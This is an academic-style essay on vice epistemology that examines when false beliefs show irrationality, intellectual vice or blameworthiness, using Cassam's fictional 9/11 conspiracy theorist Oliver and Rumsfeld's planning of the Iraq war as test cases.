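# Vice Epistemology on False Belief, Irrationality and Blame

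## From false belief to blame: what vice epistemology claims

Vice epistemology is the philosophical study of intellectual vices, also called epistemic vices. These are defects in how people think and inquire, such as gullibility, dogmatism, closed-mindedness and prejudice. Philosophers in the field ask what these defects are, what makes them bad, and how far they explain what people believe. In pursuing the last question, they have entered arguments about conspiracy theories, vaccines and the Iraq war, where a charge of vice is a criticism of real people.

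The word "vice" has a milder meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *The Anatomy of Vice*, the opening chapter of *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam goes back to the Latin *vitium*, a fault or defect, and sets aside the dictionary sense of grossly immoral conduct. The dispute is partly about how much moral meaning the word still carries.

### Where the field came from

Worries about arrogant and dogmatic thinkers go back to early Greek, Indian and Chinese philosophy. The modern field grew out of virtue epistemology, which focuses less on single beliefs than on the qualities that make someone good at getting knowledge. *Las virtudes de la epistemología de vicios* (Macías-Pozo, 2026) traces virtue epistemology to a 1980 paper by Ernest Sosa. Sosa and other "reliabilists" count a faculty such as eyesight or memory as a virtue if it reliably yields true beliefs. "Responsibilists" such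 as Linda Zagzebski focus instead on character traits for which a person can be praised or faulted. Vice epistemology descends mostly from the responsibilists, which matters for blame because people can be faulted for a closed mind but not for a poor memory.

Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) lists thirteen intellectual vices, including pride, negligence, cowardice, conformity, wishful thinking and obtuseness. The list omits gullibility, which later became the stock example. Zagzebski also observed that when somebody forms a belief badly, ordinary people criticize the person as well as calling the belief unjustified.

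Virtues nevertheless got most of the attention for years. Casey Swank's early paper on epistemic vice, published in 2000, defined the vices as traits "constitutive of unreasonableness". Wide interest took almost another fifteen years, according to Ian James Kidd's history of the field in *From vice epistemology to critical character epistemology* (2021). Heather Battaly did much of the groundwork in between. She distinguished kinds of epistemic vice, studied particular ones, and defended assessing thinkers against the complaint that this is merely *ad hominem*, an attack on the speaker instead of the argument. Cassam then named the field in *Vice Epistemology* (2016), which argues that intellectual vices exist, that they affect how people inquire, and that philosophers of knowledge should study them.

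### What counts as a vice

Much later discussion starts from the definition in Cassam's 2019 book. The book defines an epistemic vice as a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge, and that is "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible".

A character trait is a stable disposition to act, think and feel in certain ways, as an arrogant person does across many situations. An attitude is a posture towards something specific, so one can be prejudiced against a single group without being a prejudiced person in general. A way of thinking is something a person does, perhaps only now and then. Cassam's standard example is wishful thinking, in which a person gives desires more weight than evidence.

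A vice can obstruct gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. Arrogant people gain less knowledge because they do not listen. A gullible intelligence analyst who knows that a country has no banned weapons can lose that knowledge by believing an obviously untrustworthy source, and a long-winded expert may know a great deal but fail to pass it on. "Systematically" means as a rule in the actual world, which allows for lucky exceptions. Cassam takes "reprehensible" to mean only deserving of some criticism. Blindness and insomnia also obstruct knowledge, but they are not vices because nobody could fairly criticise a person for them.

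Cassam's definition does not mention false belief. He holds that knowledge requires a true belief and justified confidence in it, so a vice can obstruct knowledge without producing any false beliefs. On this account, underconfident people who drop true beliefs at the first challenge have a vice, though they may have few false beliefs. Julia Driver, whose work on virtue Cassam draws on, tied vice more closely to error. As Dolin (2025) explains in *Against obstructivism*, she takes intellectual vices to be traits that systematically produce mostly false beliefs. Cassam calls his own view obstructivism. Its main rival, the motivational account, holds that a vice is bad because of the person's motives, such as a lack of concern for the truth.

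### Four steps from belief to blame

A definition of vice does not by itself tell anyone when to accuse a particular believer. The reasoning that leads from a false belief to an accusation, in its strongest form, has four steps:

1. The belief is false, and the person keeps it although evidence against it is available.
2. Keeping it is irrational.
3. The irrationality expresses an intellectual vice.
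4. The person deserves blame.

This is a reconstruction. Its parts all appear in the literature, usually with qualifications, and each step needs its own argument.

A woman believes that the last bus home leaves at 11.40. It did until last month, when the company moved it to 11.10 and put a notice at every stop. Her belief is false, and the evidence against it is posted near her door. But if she has not seen the notice, and her brother, who drives for the company and is usually right about its timetable, told her yesterday that the bus leaves at 11.40, she is perfectly rational to believe it.

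Now suppose that she has read the notice and would remember it if anyone asked. But she has a new baby and has slept three hours a night for weeks, and she keeps planning her evening around 11.40. This is irrational, because the belief conflicts with evidence she already has, but it is hard to see a vice in it. She normally checks the timetable for everybody else, and *The Anatomy of Vice* exempts this sort of lapse, on the grounds that inattention caused by lack of sleep is an obstacle to knowledge for which one cannot reasonably criticise the person.

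In a last version, she has slept well and read the notice, but dismisses it as she dismisses most corrections. That looks like dogmatism, but it is still unclear whether she deserves blame for it. She may have grown up in a house where people were ridiculed for changing their minds, and not know that she has the habit or how to break it. If friends have been telling her about it for years and a little effort would help, blame looks much more reasonable.

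The example relies on distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "crazy beliefs". A belief is *false* when it doesn't match the facts, and careful people hold plenty of false beliefs. Whether a belief is *unjustified* depends on how the person came to hold it. Cassam requires a justified belief to have both a method that is actually reliable and a rational basis, which Dolin illustrates with medical advice. Someone who believes a quack's diagnosis is relying on an unreliable source. Someone who believes a stranger's diagnosis without any grounds, when the stranger happens to be a real doctor, has a reliable source but no rational basis. Neither belief is justified, although the second may well be true.

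To call a belief *irrational* is to say that the person has responded badly to the reasons and evidence in their possession. This can come apart from being unjustified. A quack with forged certificates and a convincing manner can take in a sensible patient, whose belief then rests on an unreliable source without being irrational. (Some philosophers would call that patient's belief justified as well, which is one reason to say which standard is in use before accusing anybody of falling short of it.)

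*Blameworthy* describes a person more than a belief. *The Anatomy of Vice* holds that we can blame someone for a vice only if the vice is harmful and the person is responsible for having it. That responsibility might lie in how the person acquired the vice or in a present ability to change it. Blame need not involve anger. *Epistemic Blame and the Normativity of Evidence* (2021) sketches an account, drawn from the work of T. M. Scanlon and others, on which one can blame people simply by trusting them less or valuing their opinions less. On that account, the dogmatic woman's friends might blame her just by thinking less of her judgement and no longer taking her word about buses. This kind of blame is much easier to defend than resentment, so it is hard to assess an argument that someone "deserves blame" without knowing which kind the speaker means.

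### Who accepts which steps

Hardly anyone disputes that people sometimes hold false beliefs against good evidence. The disagreement begins with what follows from it.

Cassam defines a vice by a trait's usual effects, but he does not hold that a false belief proves a vice, and one cannot simply infer the trait from the effect. Suppose that 250 of a town's 1,000 people are gullible, and that 20 per cent of them fall for a certain false rumour, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Then 50 gullible people believe the rumour and so do 75 others. Gullibility promotes the false belief in this town, but most of the believers are not gullible.

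Cassam also allows for causes other than vice. *Vice Epistemology* grants that many factors help to explain why people believe strange things, and cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who traced many questionable beliefs to ordinary errors in processing information, such as misreading random sequences. In the 2019 book, Cassam adds institutions, cognitive biases and immediate circumstances, and expects a satisfying explanation to draw on several of these at once. Other descriptions of the field are similarly guarded. *A novel understanding of the nature of epistemic vice* (2022), for example, refers to traits, attitudes and modes of thinking that "can account for" false beliefs and other shortfalls.

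Peels (2023), in *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism*, distinguishes full from partial vice explanations. Closed-mindedness fully explains a belief if the person would not have held it without being closed-minded, and partly explains it if closed-mindedness was one contributing factor among others. Peels defends vice explanations but still expects grievances, desires and perhaps economic and political conditions to play a part. Cassam's stated position needs only the partial kind. An accusation usually suggests more, since "you believe this because you are gullible" leaves little room for other causes.

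Cassam's position on blame has shifted somewhat. In the 2016 article, he allows that a man with serious intellectual vices may be unable to help himself, and so be open to criticism without necessarily being blameworthy. He also warns against being "excessively moralistic". In the 2019 chapter, he describes epistemic vices as "at least open to criticism and often blameworthy". In *Exploring Epistemic Vices*, a review of the book, Beatson, Joly Chock and colleagues (2019) point out that his definition requires only that vices be open to criticism, and they find it curious that so much of the book goes into showing how people can be blameworthy. They have a point, since a reader could easily come away thinking that blame was the intended conclusion.

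Some writers who borrow the concept drop the qualification. *Harming by Deceit*, a 2023 article on wrongdoing in organisations, cites Cassam for the view that vices are reprehensible because people are responsible either for acquiring them or for continuing to display them. This leaves out vices that merit criticism even though the person is responsible for neither, a possibility Cassam deliberately allows.

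The strong reading also comes partly from critics. Neil Levy, probably the most persistent of them, writes about "bad beliefs", which the overwhelming weight of evidence contradicts and which people hold despite being in an excellent position to know that it does. Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, accepts that such beliefs exist but denies that irrationality or vice is a particularly important cause of them. He treats the two as separate explanations, with irrationality popular among psychologists and vice confined almost entirely to philosophers, and he describes vice as a failure "akin to a moral failure". On this account, a vice theorist does not need to claim that people who hold bad beliefs are irrational. Levy's description partly fits the tradition, which modelled intellectual virtues on moral ones, but it is hard to reconcile with Cassam's warning about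 moralism. It also separates vice from irrationality, whereas Cassam connects them by holding that beliefs which come from vices like dogmatism lack justification.

Still, the critics' strong reading has a basis in Cassam's examples. The blog post *Cassam on Conspiracy-Theory Thinking* (2015) quotes an essay Cassam wrote for the magazine *Aeon*, in which Oliver, an imaginary conspiracy theorist, is "gullible because he believes things for which he has no good evidence". Taken alone, that sentence implies that the belief itself proves the vice. *The Anatomy of Vice* similarly, in passing, calls senior American officials gullible if they believed the reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. By that standard, an official who believed the reports on the word of an agency with a good record would be gullible, which cannot be right. Cassam's general statements do not support inferring the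 vice from the belief in either case.

### Where the cases bear

Seven cases, some invented and some real, test different steps in the chain, mainly the step from irrationality to vice. Cassam uses the case of Oliver, who believes that the American government brought down the twin towers, to argue that a man's character can explain what his stated reasons don't. Donald Rumsfeld's planning for the Iraq war raises the same issue about a real person, with cognitive bias and institutional pressure as alternatives to character as the explanation. A thought experiment about Galileo and a careless brother concerns what makes a trait a vice, and research on Covid-19 misinformation concerns whether people who score higher on measures of vice believe more falsehoods.

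Climate change denial bears on an earlier step, the charge of irrationality, because Levy argues that people can come to deny climate change by reasonably trusting others. Battaly's example of a young man in the Swat valley whom the Taliban indoctrinated bears on blame, because he is dogmatic but had very little say in becoming so. The case of parents who refused the MMR vaccine for their children involves every step from false belief to blame. It also involves what Kidd calls vice-charging, in which one person accuses another of an epistemic vice and may be wrong.

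## A fictional 9/11 conspiracy theorist: explaining a belief by character

Oliver, the conspiracy theorist at the centre of Cassam's 2016 article, spends much of his free time reading about 9/11 and considers himself an expert on it. He believes that al-Qaeda did not carry out the attacks, and that the twin towers fell because government agents had planted explosives in them beforehand, not because of the aircraft and the fires.

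When asked why he believes this, Oliver says that aircraft impacts could not physically have made the towers collapse, and that an article on a conspiracy website proves it. He adds that the debris contained explosive residues. Cassam points out that there were no such residues, and that reputable studies have shown that the impacts could have caused the collapse.

Oliver's other sources are much like the website: paranoid talk radio and a small circle of friends who share his outlook. When well-informed people rebut him, he likes to reply that of course they would say that, and he counts the rebuttal as more evidence of a conspiracy.

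### Reasons and character

Oliver's answers give what philosophers call a rationalizing explanation, which explains a belief by the believer's own reasons for it. The term does not imply that the reasons are bad or are excuses. We also give a rationalizing explanation when we say that an engineer believes the impacts could have destroyed the towers because she has studied the calculations, but hardly anyone would then ask what sort of person she is.

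Cassam thinks we do want to ask this about Oliver, because his reasons are so poor. If we keep asking Oliver why, he can eventually say only that he trusts a website. That doesn't explain why he trusts the website and not the engineers. Cassam gives a character explanation, on which Oliver believes the theory because he is "gullible, cynical and prejudiced". Oliver is gullible in the dictionary sense of being easily duped. He is cynical, but only about legitimate sources. His prejudice is that he gives some people more credibility than they deserve and others less, an idea Cassam takes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker.

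The two explanations are connected, since Cassam holds that Oliver's reasons seem like reasons to him only because of these vices. Without his unwarranted cynicism about official studies, Oliver would accept their finding that the impacts could have brought the towers down. He would then lose his main argument, that the towers could not have collapsed without explosives.

This is plausible, but it shows only that Oliver's distrust of the studies matters, not that the distrust comes from his character. If a usually reliable friend had wrongly told him that the investigators faked their data, he would distrust the studies just as much, and his argument would look just as good to him. Cassam therefore needs separate evidence that Oliver has the vices.

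Cassam notes that Oliver is the one person who does not think gullibility explains his belief. Oliver's denial doesn't settle the question, since a sensible person would also deny being gullible.

### What would show that Oliver is gullible?

*The Problem of Conspiracism* (Dentith 2017), the fullest critique of the Oliver case, quotes several lines from Cassam's earlier *Aeon* essay side by side. In one, Cassam writes that Oliver thinks 9/11 was an inside job because he is gullible. In another, he writes that Oliver is gullible because he believes things without good evidence. If this is the whole explanation, it is circular, because Oliver's belief is the only evidence of the gullibility that is supposed to explain it. Molière's doctor reasons the same way when he explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

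An explanation can be informative even when we infer the cause from the very thing it explains. A doctor can infer measles from a rash and then explain the rash by the measles, because "measles" means more than "whatever caused this rash". The diagnosis also implies that the patient probably has a fever, that a blood test will come back positive, and that unvaccinated siblings are at risk. Similarly, calling Oliver gullible explains his belief about the towers only if it implies something else about him that we could check without looking at that belief.

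The 2016 article also describes how Oliver treats his sources. This is better evidence of his character than the belief alone, because two people can hold the same belief and treat sources very differently. But it is not fully independent of the belief. Anyone who thinks the government murdered thousands of its own citizens has good reason to distrust its reports on the attacks, so Oliver's distrust might result from his belief. It would help to know which came first. If he trusted official inquiries until a friend talked him into the demolition theory, cynicism cannot explain how he acquired the belief, though it may help to explain why he keeps it.

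Gullibility alone also doesn't explain why Oliver rejects the official account, which he has heard many times from confident people. A gullible person should be easy for anyone to persuade, including officials. Cassam deals with this by adding selective cynicism, but the combination fits almost any mistake about whom to trust, since believing the wrong people counts as gullibility and disbelieving the right ones counts as cynicism. To predict which mistake Oliver will make next, we have to add that he favours conspiracist sources, which is very close to what we wanted to explain.

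Cassam then attributes nearly every error Oliver makes to a vice. Oliver ignores evidence because he is negligent, relies on bad sources because he is gullible, and jumps to conclusions because he is "lazy and careless". But a few pages later Cassam says that Oliver certainly isn't looking for the easiest path, and describes him searching the web, reading books and studying video footage of the attacks, so it is hard to see what "lazy" means here apart from "jumps to conclusions".

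Better evidence is easy to imagine. Perhaps Oliver has twice given his bank details to strangers on the telephone, or buys miracle cures, or fell for a string of hoaxes before 2001 that had nothing to do with governments. It would also matter whether he ever turns anything down. If he accepts the demolition theory but has looked into the claim that the aircraft were holograms and rejected it, he has at least some discernment. On all this, Cassam says only that "perhaps" Oliver is generally the kind of person who is easily conned. He also asks us to suppose that Oliver believes the moon landing was a fake and AIDS a government plot, but these are further beliefs of the same kind. (C. Thi Nguyen's rereading of Oliver, which matters more for the climate change case, looks to the company he keeps.)

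### Careless about politics, careful about mortgages

Cassam expects that evidence about a real Oliver would probably be mixed. He imagines that Oliver might compare mortgages perfectly well and show none of the vices that spoil his 9/11 research. This would be a serious problem on a strict view of character, which Cassam calls globalism. Globalists expect a person with a trait to respond the same way wherever the person's reasons are the same, so a gullible man should be gullible about mortgages too.

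Cassam replies that most traits are "in-between" traits, which show up in more than one situation but not in everything a person does. Someone who often gives money to homeless people is still generous if she sometimes walks past because she is in a hurry, and someone can be a careful driver and a careless cook. But he would be surprised if Oliver's thinking were impeccable apart from conspiracy theories.

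Cassam is right that we can't expect people to be consistent. But the generous woman's lapses are scattered, so we would probably recognise her generosity from almost any month of her life. Oliver's good judgement covers a whole area, and this may have little to do with character. Like most people, he may think harder when a mistake would harm him. A bad mortgage would cost him thousands of pounds, whereas a false belief about 9/11 does him very little harm.

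How inconsistent can someone be and still count as gullible? Suppose someone shows Oliver twenty false stories: five about 9/11, five about other supposed conspiracies, five about everyday politics with no conspiracy involved, and five about money. The average person believes one story in each group.

| | 9/11 | Other conspiracies | Everyday politics | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gullible in general | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
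| Gullible about politics | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Prone to conspiracy theories | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong about 9/11 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "gullible about politics" result would suit Cassam. It allows for the exception for money, and we would still learn that Oliver falls for political stories with no conspiracy in them. With the "wrong about 9/11" result, calling Oliver "gullible about 9/11" would only restate what needs explaining.

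The hard case is a man who is prone to conspiracy theories and to nothing else. This is a real pattern, and knowing about it would help us guess how he will respond to the next conspiracy theory. Cassam would count such a general propensity as a character trait, and perhaps as a vice in its own right, but it explains little about why Oliver believes one particular conspiracy theory. Cassam's more ambitious hypothesis is that broader vices such as gullibility underlie the propensity, though he concedes that the psychological studies he cites do not test it.

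An in-between trait can explain a belief if it covers much more than that belief and we say what it covers before we see the results. Otherwise, each failed prediction can become another exception, like mortgages. Cassam has a good answer to philosophers who say that inconsistent traits are not traits, but he has not specified Oliver's gullibility precisely enough for anyone to show that the explanation is wrong.

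### Some conspiracy theories are true

Philosophers who work on conspiracy theories have a different complaint. Many of them, including Charles Pigden and M. R. X. Dentith, define a conspiracy theory as any explanation of an event that cites a conspiracy as a salient cause. This definition also covers the official account of 9/11, since al-Qaeda's members plotted in secret, and the accepted accounts of Watergate and the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

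Pigden argues, in a passage Dentith quotes, that a historically and politically literate person must think history books and the news are reasonably reliable. These sources report some conspiracies as facts, so every literate person believes some conspiracy theories, and believing them cannot by itself be a sign of irrationality or vice. Pigden and Dentith conclude that we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, a position known as particularism. Generalists think we can say something against conspiracy theories as a class before looking at the details. Pigden also sees a practical danger in generalism, because conspirators have an easier time if journalists and prosecutors treat all talk of conspiracy with disdain.

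None of this helps Oliver much, because particularists want us to examine the evidence for controlled demolition, and when we do, the theory fails. Dentith is more generous, objecting that the theory is not obviously baseless and that advocates such as Richard Gage have detailed and even sophisticated arguments. That is a fair point about Gage, whom it would be odd to call easily duped, but a sophisticated argument can still be bad.

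Particularism counts more strongly against generalising from Oliver. Dentith suggests that Oliver may be a gullible person who happens to be a conspiracy theorist, in which case we can learn little from him about other conspiracy theorists. Dentith reserves the word "conspiracist" for people who believe conspiracy theories because of something other than arguments and evidence, and doubts that there are many of them. A conspiracist can even be right. Someone might believe, purely out of hatred for Tony Blair and George W. Bush, that the stated reasons for invading Iraq were disinformation. Dentith thinks that this belief is true, but the person holds it for a bad reason, and an explanation by character might fit them as well as it fits Oliver.

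Dentith's other objection is that Cassam made Oliver up, so whatever Oliver believes is irrational "by stipulation of his creator" (Dentith 2023, *Some Conspiracy Theories*). Cassam anticipated this in 2016. He granted that situationists, who explain conduct mainly by circumstances, could object that nothing follows about real people, and he turned to psychological research for support. He seems right to supplement the example with research, since a made-up case can show what a character explanation would look like and how it differs from a list of reasons, but not how many believers the explanation fits.

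Not all of Dentith's criticisms are fair. In the 2017 paper, Dentith objects that Cassam's later version of Oliver no longer does anything resembling research and offers no arguments. But the 2016 article describes both his research and his arguments, even if Cassam thinks little of them.

### Bad reasoning without bad character

If many conspiracy theorists reason badly, a critic might be able to say so without mentioning vice. Keith Harris takes roughly this approach in *What's Epistemically Wrong with Conspiracy Theorising?* (2018). Harris agrees with the particularists that the standard criticisms fail to show that conspiracy theorising is always irrational, but argues that certain errors are widespread among conspiracy theorists.

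One is a faulty version of *modus tollens*, the valid argument "if A, then B; not B; so not A". The faulty version adds probabilities: "if the official account were true, we probably would not see this odd fact; we do see it; so the official account is probably false". The conclusion does not follow. If a lottery is fair, Maria almost certainly won't win it, but her winning would not show that the lottery is probably rigged.

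How much an odd fact should shake our confidence in the official account depends on how well the rival theory predicts it and how likely each theory was to begin with. Suppose the evidence so far favours the official account over demolition by 99 to 1. Then a strange coincidence turns up, which had a 1 in 100 chance if the official account is true and a 1 in 50 chance if the demolition theory is. The coincidence is twice as likely on the demolition theory, so the odds fall by half, to just under 50 to 1. A person who looks only at the "1 in 100" will think the official account is in serious doubt, when it is still far more likely than demolition.

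Harris also argues that conspiracy theorists put great effort into uncovering the truth and little into checking their own biases, and that their distrust of common sources leaves them without good grounds for their own explanations. The last point applies to Oliver. If he is right to distrust the engineers and the press, he should perhaps suspend judgement about why the towers fell, but he would still need a positive reason to believe that explosives brought them down.

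People who make these errors can still have many intellectual virtues, such as patience and curiosity. The errors are also common. Many people who accept the official account of 9/11 would fall for the faulty *modus tollens* on another subject, so the error suggests a vice peculiar to conspiracy theorists only if conspiracy theorists make it more often than others do. Harris allows for Pigden's suggestion that other vices may be more prevalent among people who reject conspiracy theories. Kurtis Hagen replies in *Is Conspiracy Theorizing Really Epistemically Problematic?* (2020) that Harris's criticisms achieve little more than the standard ones Harris rejected.

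More recent defences of generalism concentrate on the theories. Noordhof (2025), in *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against believing any conspiracy theory that has them, although strong enough evidence could outweigh them:

- The theory contradicts an official story that has good support from relevant experts.
- It contradicts what most relevant experts think, where experts who merely defer to one another do not count separately.
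- Its defenders neutralise counterevidence for the sake of it.
- It explains events by attributing motives and plans to people so freely that some explanation would be available whatever the evidence.

Oliver neutralises counterevidence by treating rebuttals as part of the plot. Suppose he grants that planting explosives in two occupied skyscrapers would normally leave traces. Nobody finds any, so he adds that the conspirators removed them. Scientists also protect their theories by changing background assumptions, which can be reasonable, but they then look for ways to test the change. A large clean-up would leave traces of its own, such as signs of workers and vehicles. If Oliver isn't interested in looking for them, he has changed his assumptions only to save the theory.

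Noordhof's account also allows us to blame someone without first showing that they have a vice. On his view, a person is blameworthy if they believe a theory while at least implicitly aware that it has these features. He exempts a patient who hears from a trusted medical practitioner that officials are covering up a problem with vaccines, and who knows nothing else about the theory. Oliver knows that the experts disagree with him, since he has a stock reply to them. So Noordhof could blame him for this belief however he reasons about mortgages. This charge is much easier to support than Cassam's, but it doesn't explain why Oliver reasons as he does.

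Particularists grant some of this. In *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, Dentith (2022) accepts that certain features make a conspiracy theory suspicious but, according to Noordhof, still wants it investigated before we conclude that we should not believe it. Dentith adds in the 2023 paper that the conspiracy theories we know to be bad are mostly ones somebody has already investigated, so they may be a poor guide to the rest.

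The dispute is partly about what "conspiracy theory" means. Thorpe and Kallestrup (2025), in *Genuine Generalism*, argue that both sides are currently right, given what each means by the term. They propose a definition closer to the ordinary one, on which the testimony of people better placed to know undermines a conspiracy theory. Generalism then follows from the definition. But it is hard to tell when the people who reject a theory really are better placed. *Contrarianism, conspiracy theories, and epistemic forgeries* (2025) supports the particularists on this point with cases where no superior official account exists and cases where someone has faked official authority. These cases give Oliver little support, because the engineering studies of the towers are not forgeries.

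In a conference talk, Dentith and Pigden (2026) maintained that generalist accounts cannot be "both true and telling". They argued that generalists may be right to claim a mild initial doubt about conspiracy theories, but that this cannot justify dismissing the theories unexamined, and that any claim strong enough to justify it is wrong. This seems too quick, because nobody has time to investigate everything, and a patent clerk can reasonably reject a perpetual motion machine without building it. Whether a conspiracy theory deserves the same treatment depends on how strong the initial case against it is, and the case against controlled demolition is now very strong.

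Cassam no longer explains conspiracy theories mainly by character. In his 2019 book *Conspiracy Theories*, which Dentith quotes, he writes that they need to be understood "first and foremost in political terms" and calls the intellectual character of conspiracy theorists "a side issue".

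## Rumsfeld and the planning of the Iraq war: character, bias or institution?

Cassam invented Oliver, so the only facts about him are the ones Cassam supplied. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary from 2001 to 2006, left a large public record, so we can check an explanation based on his character against independent evidence.

*The Anatomy of Vice* takes the case from a history of the Iraq war by the journalist Thomas Ricks, who blames much of the failure on the war's planners. In Ricks's account, General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, and other senior officers argued that pacifying Iraq would take at least 300,000 troops. Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, insisted on a far smaller force, and Wolfowitz called estimates of several hundred thousand "wildly off the mark". When looting broke out in Baghdad after the 2003 invasion, the army lacked the soldiers to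 stop it, and Rumsfeld commented that "stuff happens".

Ricks calls the planners arrogant, "impervious to evidence" and unable to deal with mistakes. Cassam adds dogmatism, closed-mindedness, prejudice, wishful thinking, overconfidence and gullibility. He says he is not concerned with whether Ricks is right, and mostly qualifies his claims with "if Ricks is correct", but he sometimes drops the condition and writes that arrogance was Rumsfeld's problem.

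### How arrogance blocks knowledge

Cassam's account starts from the fact that hard questions usually require other people's expertise. A defence secretary cannot work out alone how many soldiers it takes to keep order in a country of 26 million people. He has to ask officers who have done something similar and be willing to change his mind. An arrogant man thinks himself intellectually superior, so he infers that an officer who disagrees with him is mistaken. According to Ricks, Rumsfeld attributed military dissent about Iraq to ignorance. Further dissent therefore could not correct his false belief, and he based the war plan on that belief.

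Cassam's story works only if Shinseki knew how many troops were needed. Cassam asks us to suppose that he did, and accepts that there is nothing wrong with ignoring people who don't know what they are talking about. But Shinseki's words were tentative. Schmitt (2003), in *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size*, reported him as telling the Senate that several hundred thousand soldiers was "probably, you know, a figure that would be required", and that the regional commander, General Tommy Franks, would settle the precise number. It is a stretch to call this knowledge, though it was an experienced officer's estimate and well worth hearing.

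The opposing figure also needs correcting. Cassam, following Ricks, says Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz insisted on fewer than 40,000 troops. But Schmitt reported that Pentagon officials expected about 100,000 American troops in postwar Iraq, plus tens of thousands from allies. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier stage. AlterNet's *Rumsfeld Blames the Generals for Poor Pre-War Planning* (2008) quotes a McClatchy report that Central Command, Franks's headquarters, first proposed 380,000 troops to invade and occupy Iraq, and that Rumsfeld's "opening bid" was about 40,000. By February 2003, the two sides differed by a factor of about three, not seven or eight. That is still a big disagreement, but it is much less bizarre, and there is less need to explain it by a defect of character.

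### Hindsight

Cassam writes that it seems obvious in retrospect that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz should have listened to Shinseki. Others came to agree after seeing the violence that followed the invasion. Senator John McCain said in April 2004 that Shinseki "now looks prescient", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*. The Center for Public Integrity quotes Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, telling the Senate in 2006 that there had been "clearly insufficient troops".

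People who know how things turned out tend to overrate how well they would have handled the problem. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns of this "hindsight bias" in critics of intelligence failures, and it could easily affect judgements of vice. An official who overrules a worried general looks decisive if the worry proves unfounded and arrogant if it proves justified, although he has done the same thing in both cases.

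We can correct for this by looking at what people thought at the time. The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006) collects estimates of the occupation force, mostly from early 2003. Two analysts at the Army War College suggested about 100,000 troops, a retired colonel with peacekeeping experience 75,000, and two scholars at the Brookings Institution 100,000 to 200,000. The United States kept about 130,000 troops in Iraq. If that was too few, several independent experts had made much the same mistake as the Pentagon. Past occupations were little help. The Balkans had about 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, which would mean 520,000 troops in Iraq, and Afghanistan had fewer than one per thousand, which would mean fewer than 26,000.

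But there were also good arguments for a large force before the war. Brookings' *Shinseki vs. Wolfowitz*, an op-ed from the week after the Senate hearing, scales up from Bosnia to get about 250,000 troops and calls Shinseki's estimate reasonable. Wolfowitz had told Congress that Iraq had no history of ethnic strife like Bosnia's, and the op-ed counters by citing Saddam Hussein's attacks on the Kurds and the Shia.

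So a sensible person could have arrived at something like Rumsfeld's number. His confidence is harder to defend. When a reporter asked him about Shinseki's estimate, he said the answer was "not knowable" because there were so many variables, then said it was "reasonably certain" that several hundred thousand was far from the mark. The two claims are consistent, since you can have no idea how many people will come to a village fair and still be sure it won't be 50,000. But Rumsfeld could rule out Shinseki's figure only if he had good reason to think the occupation would go smoothly, and recent experience in the Balkans gave him reason to doubt it. If vice explains anything here, it probably explains how readily he dismissed the general's estimate.

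### The office and the man

One rival explanation is based on Rumsfeld's position. Cassam adapts it from the philosopher Sally Haslanger's work on social inequality. In *Social Structure, Narrative and Explanation*, Haslanger (2015) describes a couple who want to share childcare equally but whose employer pays only for maternity leave. The woman takes the leave and later chooses more flexible hours, and ten years on the man earns much more than she does. The pay gap can be explained without assuming that anyone is sexist. In another example, borrowed from Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to award exactly one A, and Mary gets it. Saying that "she wrote an original and thoughtful final" doesn't adequately explain her grade, because under that rule such a paper earns an A only if it is also the best in the class.

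The institutional explanation is that Rumsfeld ran a department with its own traditions and links to arms manufacturers, and that the interests he represented limited what he could do. Cassam replies that none of this explains why Rumsfeld put military dissent down to ignorance. If anything, a defence secretary's position should make him listen to soldiers, and Cassam finds it implausible that anybody else in the job would have behaved the same way.

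That is a good reply to a vague structural explanation, but The American Interest offers a more specific one. On its account, nobody in the government, including the uniformed services, the State Department and the CIA, planned properly for an occupation because nobody wanted one. Serious planning would have required someone to fight for money, people and equipment. Without such planning, every estimate of the troops needed, including Shinseki's, was a guess.

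The army was also so small that any defence secretary would have struggled to keep several hundred thousand troops in Iraq for long. It had 340,000 soldiers in combat units, half on active duty and half in the National Guard. Its guidelines let active units deploy one year in three and Guard units one year in six, so it could keep only about 85,000 combat soldiers abroad indefinitely (170,000/3 + 170,000/6).

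The size of the army explains why Rumsfeld would not want to send 300,000 troops, but it gave him no reason to believe that fewer would be enough. Moving from "we can't send them" to "we won't need them" is wishful thinking. The army's size explains why that thought was tempting, but not why Rumsfeld gave in to it, if he did. Similarly, in Garfinkel's example, the teacher's rule explains why only one student got an A, while the quality of Mary's paper relative to the others explains why that student was Mary.

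Institutions can also help produce the vices. Monypenny, in *Epistemic Character Damage and Normative Contextualism*, discusses environments and institutions that promote epistemic vice. Kidd, in *Epistemic Corruption and Social Oppression*, quotes Robin Dillon's view that character is partly a matter of social and political context. A man may well become arrogant if hardly anyone dares to contradict him for decades.

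A powerful man's character also shapes his institution. Planning slides from August 2002, which Battle and Blanton edited for publication, show that Central Command expected only 5,000 American troops to remain in Iraq by December 2006. Although this forecast looks like strong evidence of institutional optimism, the optimism may have been partly Rumsfeld's, because another slide describes the planning as directed by the president and the defence secretary and "limited to a very small group".

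### Bias

The other rival explanation is cognitive bias. Biases are systematic errors that come from the mental shortcuts everybody uses. Confirmation bias, for example, is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks, and to read unclear evidence as supporting it. Cassam calls such explanations "sub-personal" because they refer to how human minds work in general, not to what a particular person is like.

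His example is the official intelligence estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A Senate committee later found that analysts had accepted information that fitted this presumption more readily than information that contradicted it. They treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive, and when United Nations inspectors failed to find active weapons programmes, many analysts did not consider this significant. The committee also found that the agencies had formal procedures for challenging assumptions but had not used them, so the failure was as much institutional as mental.

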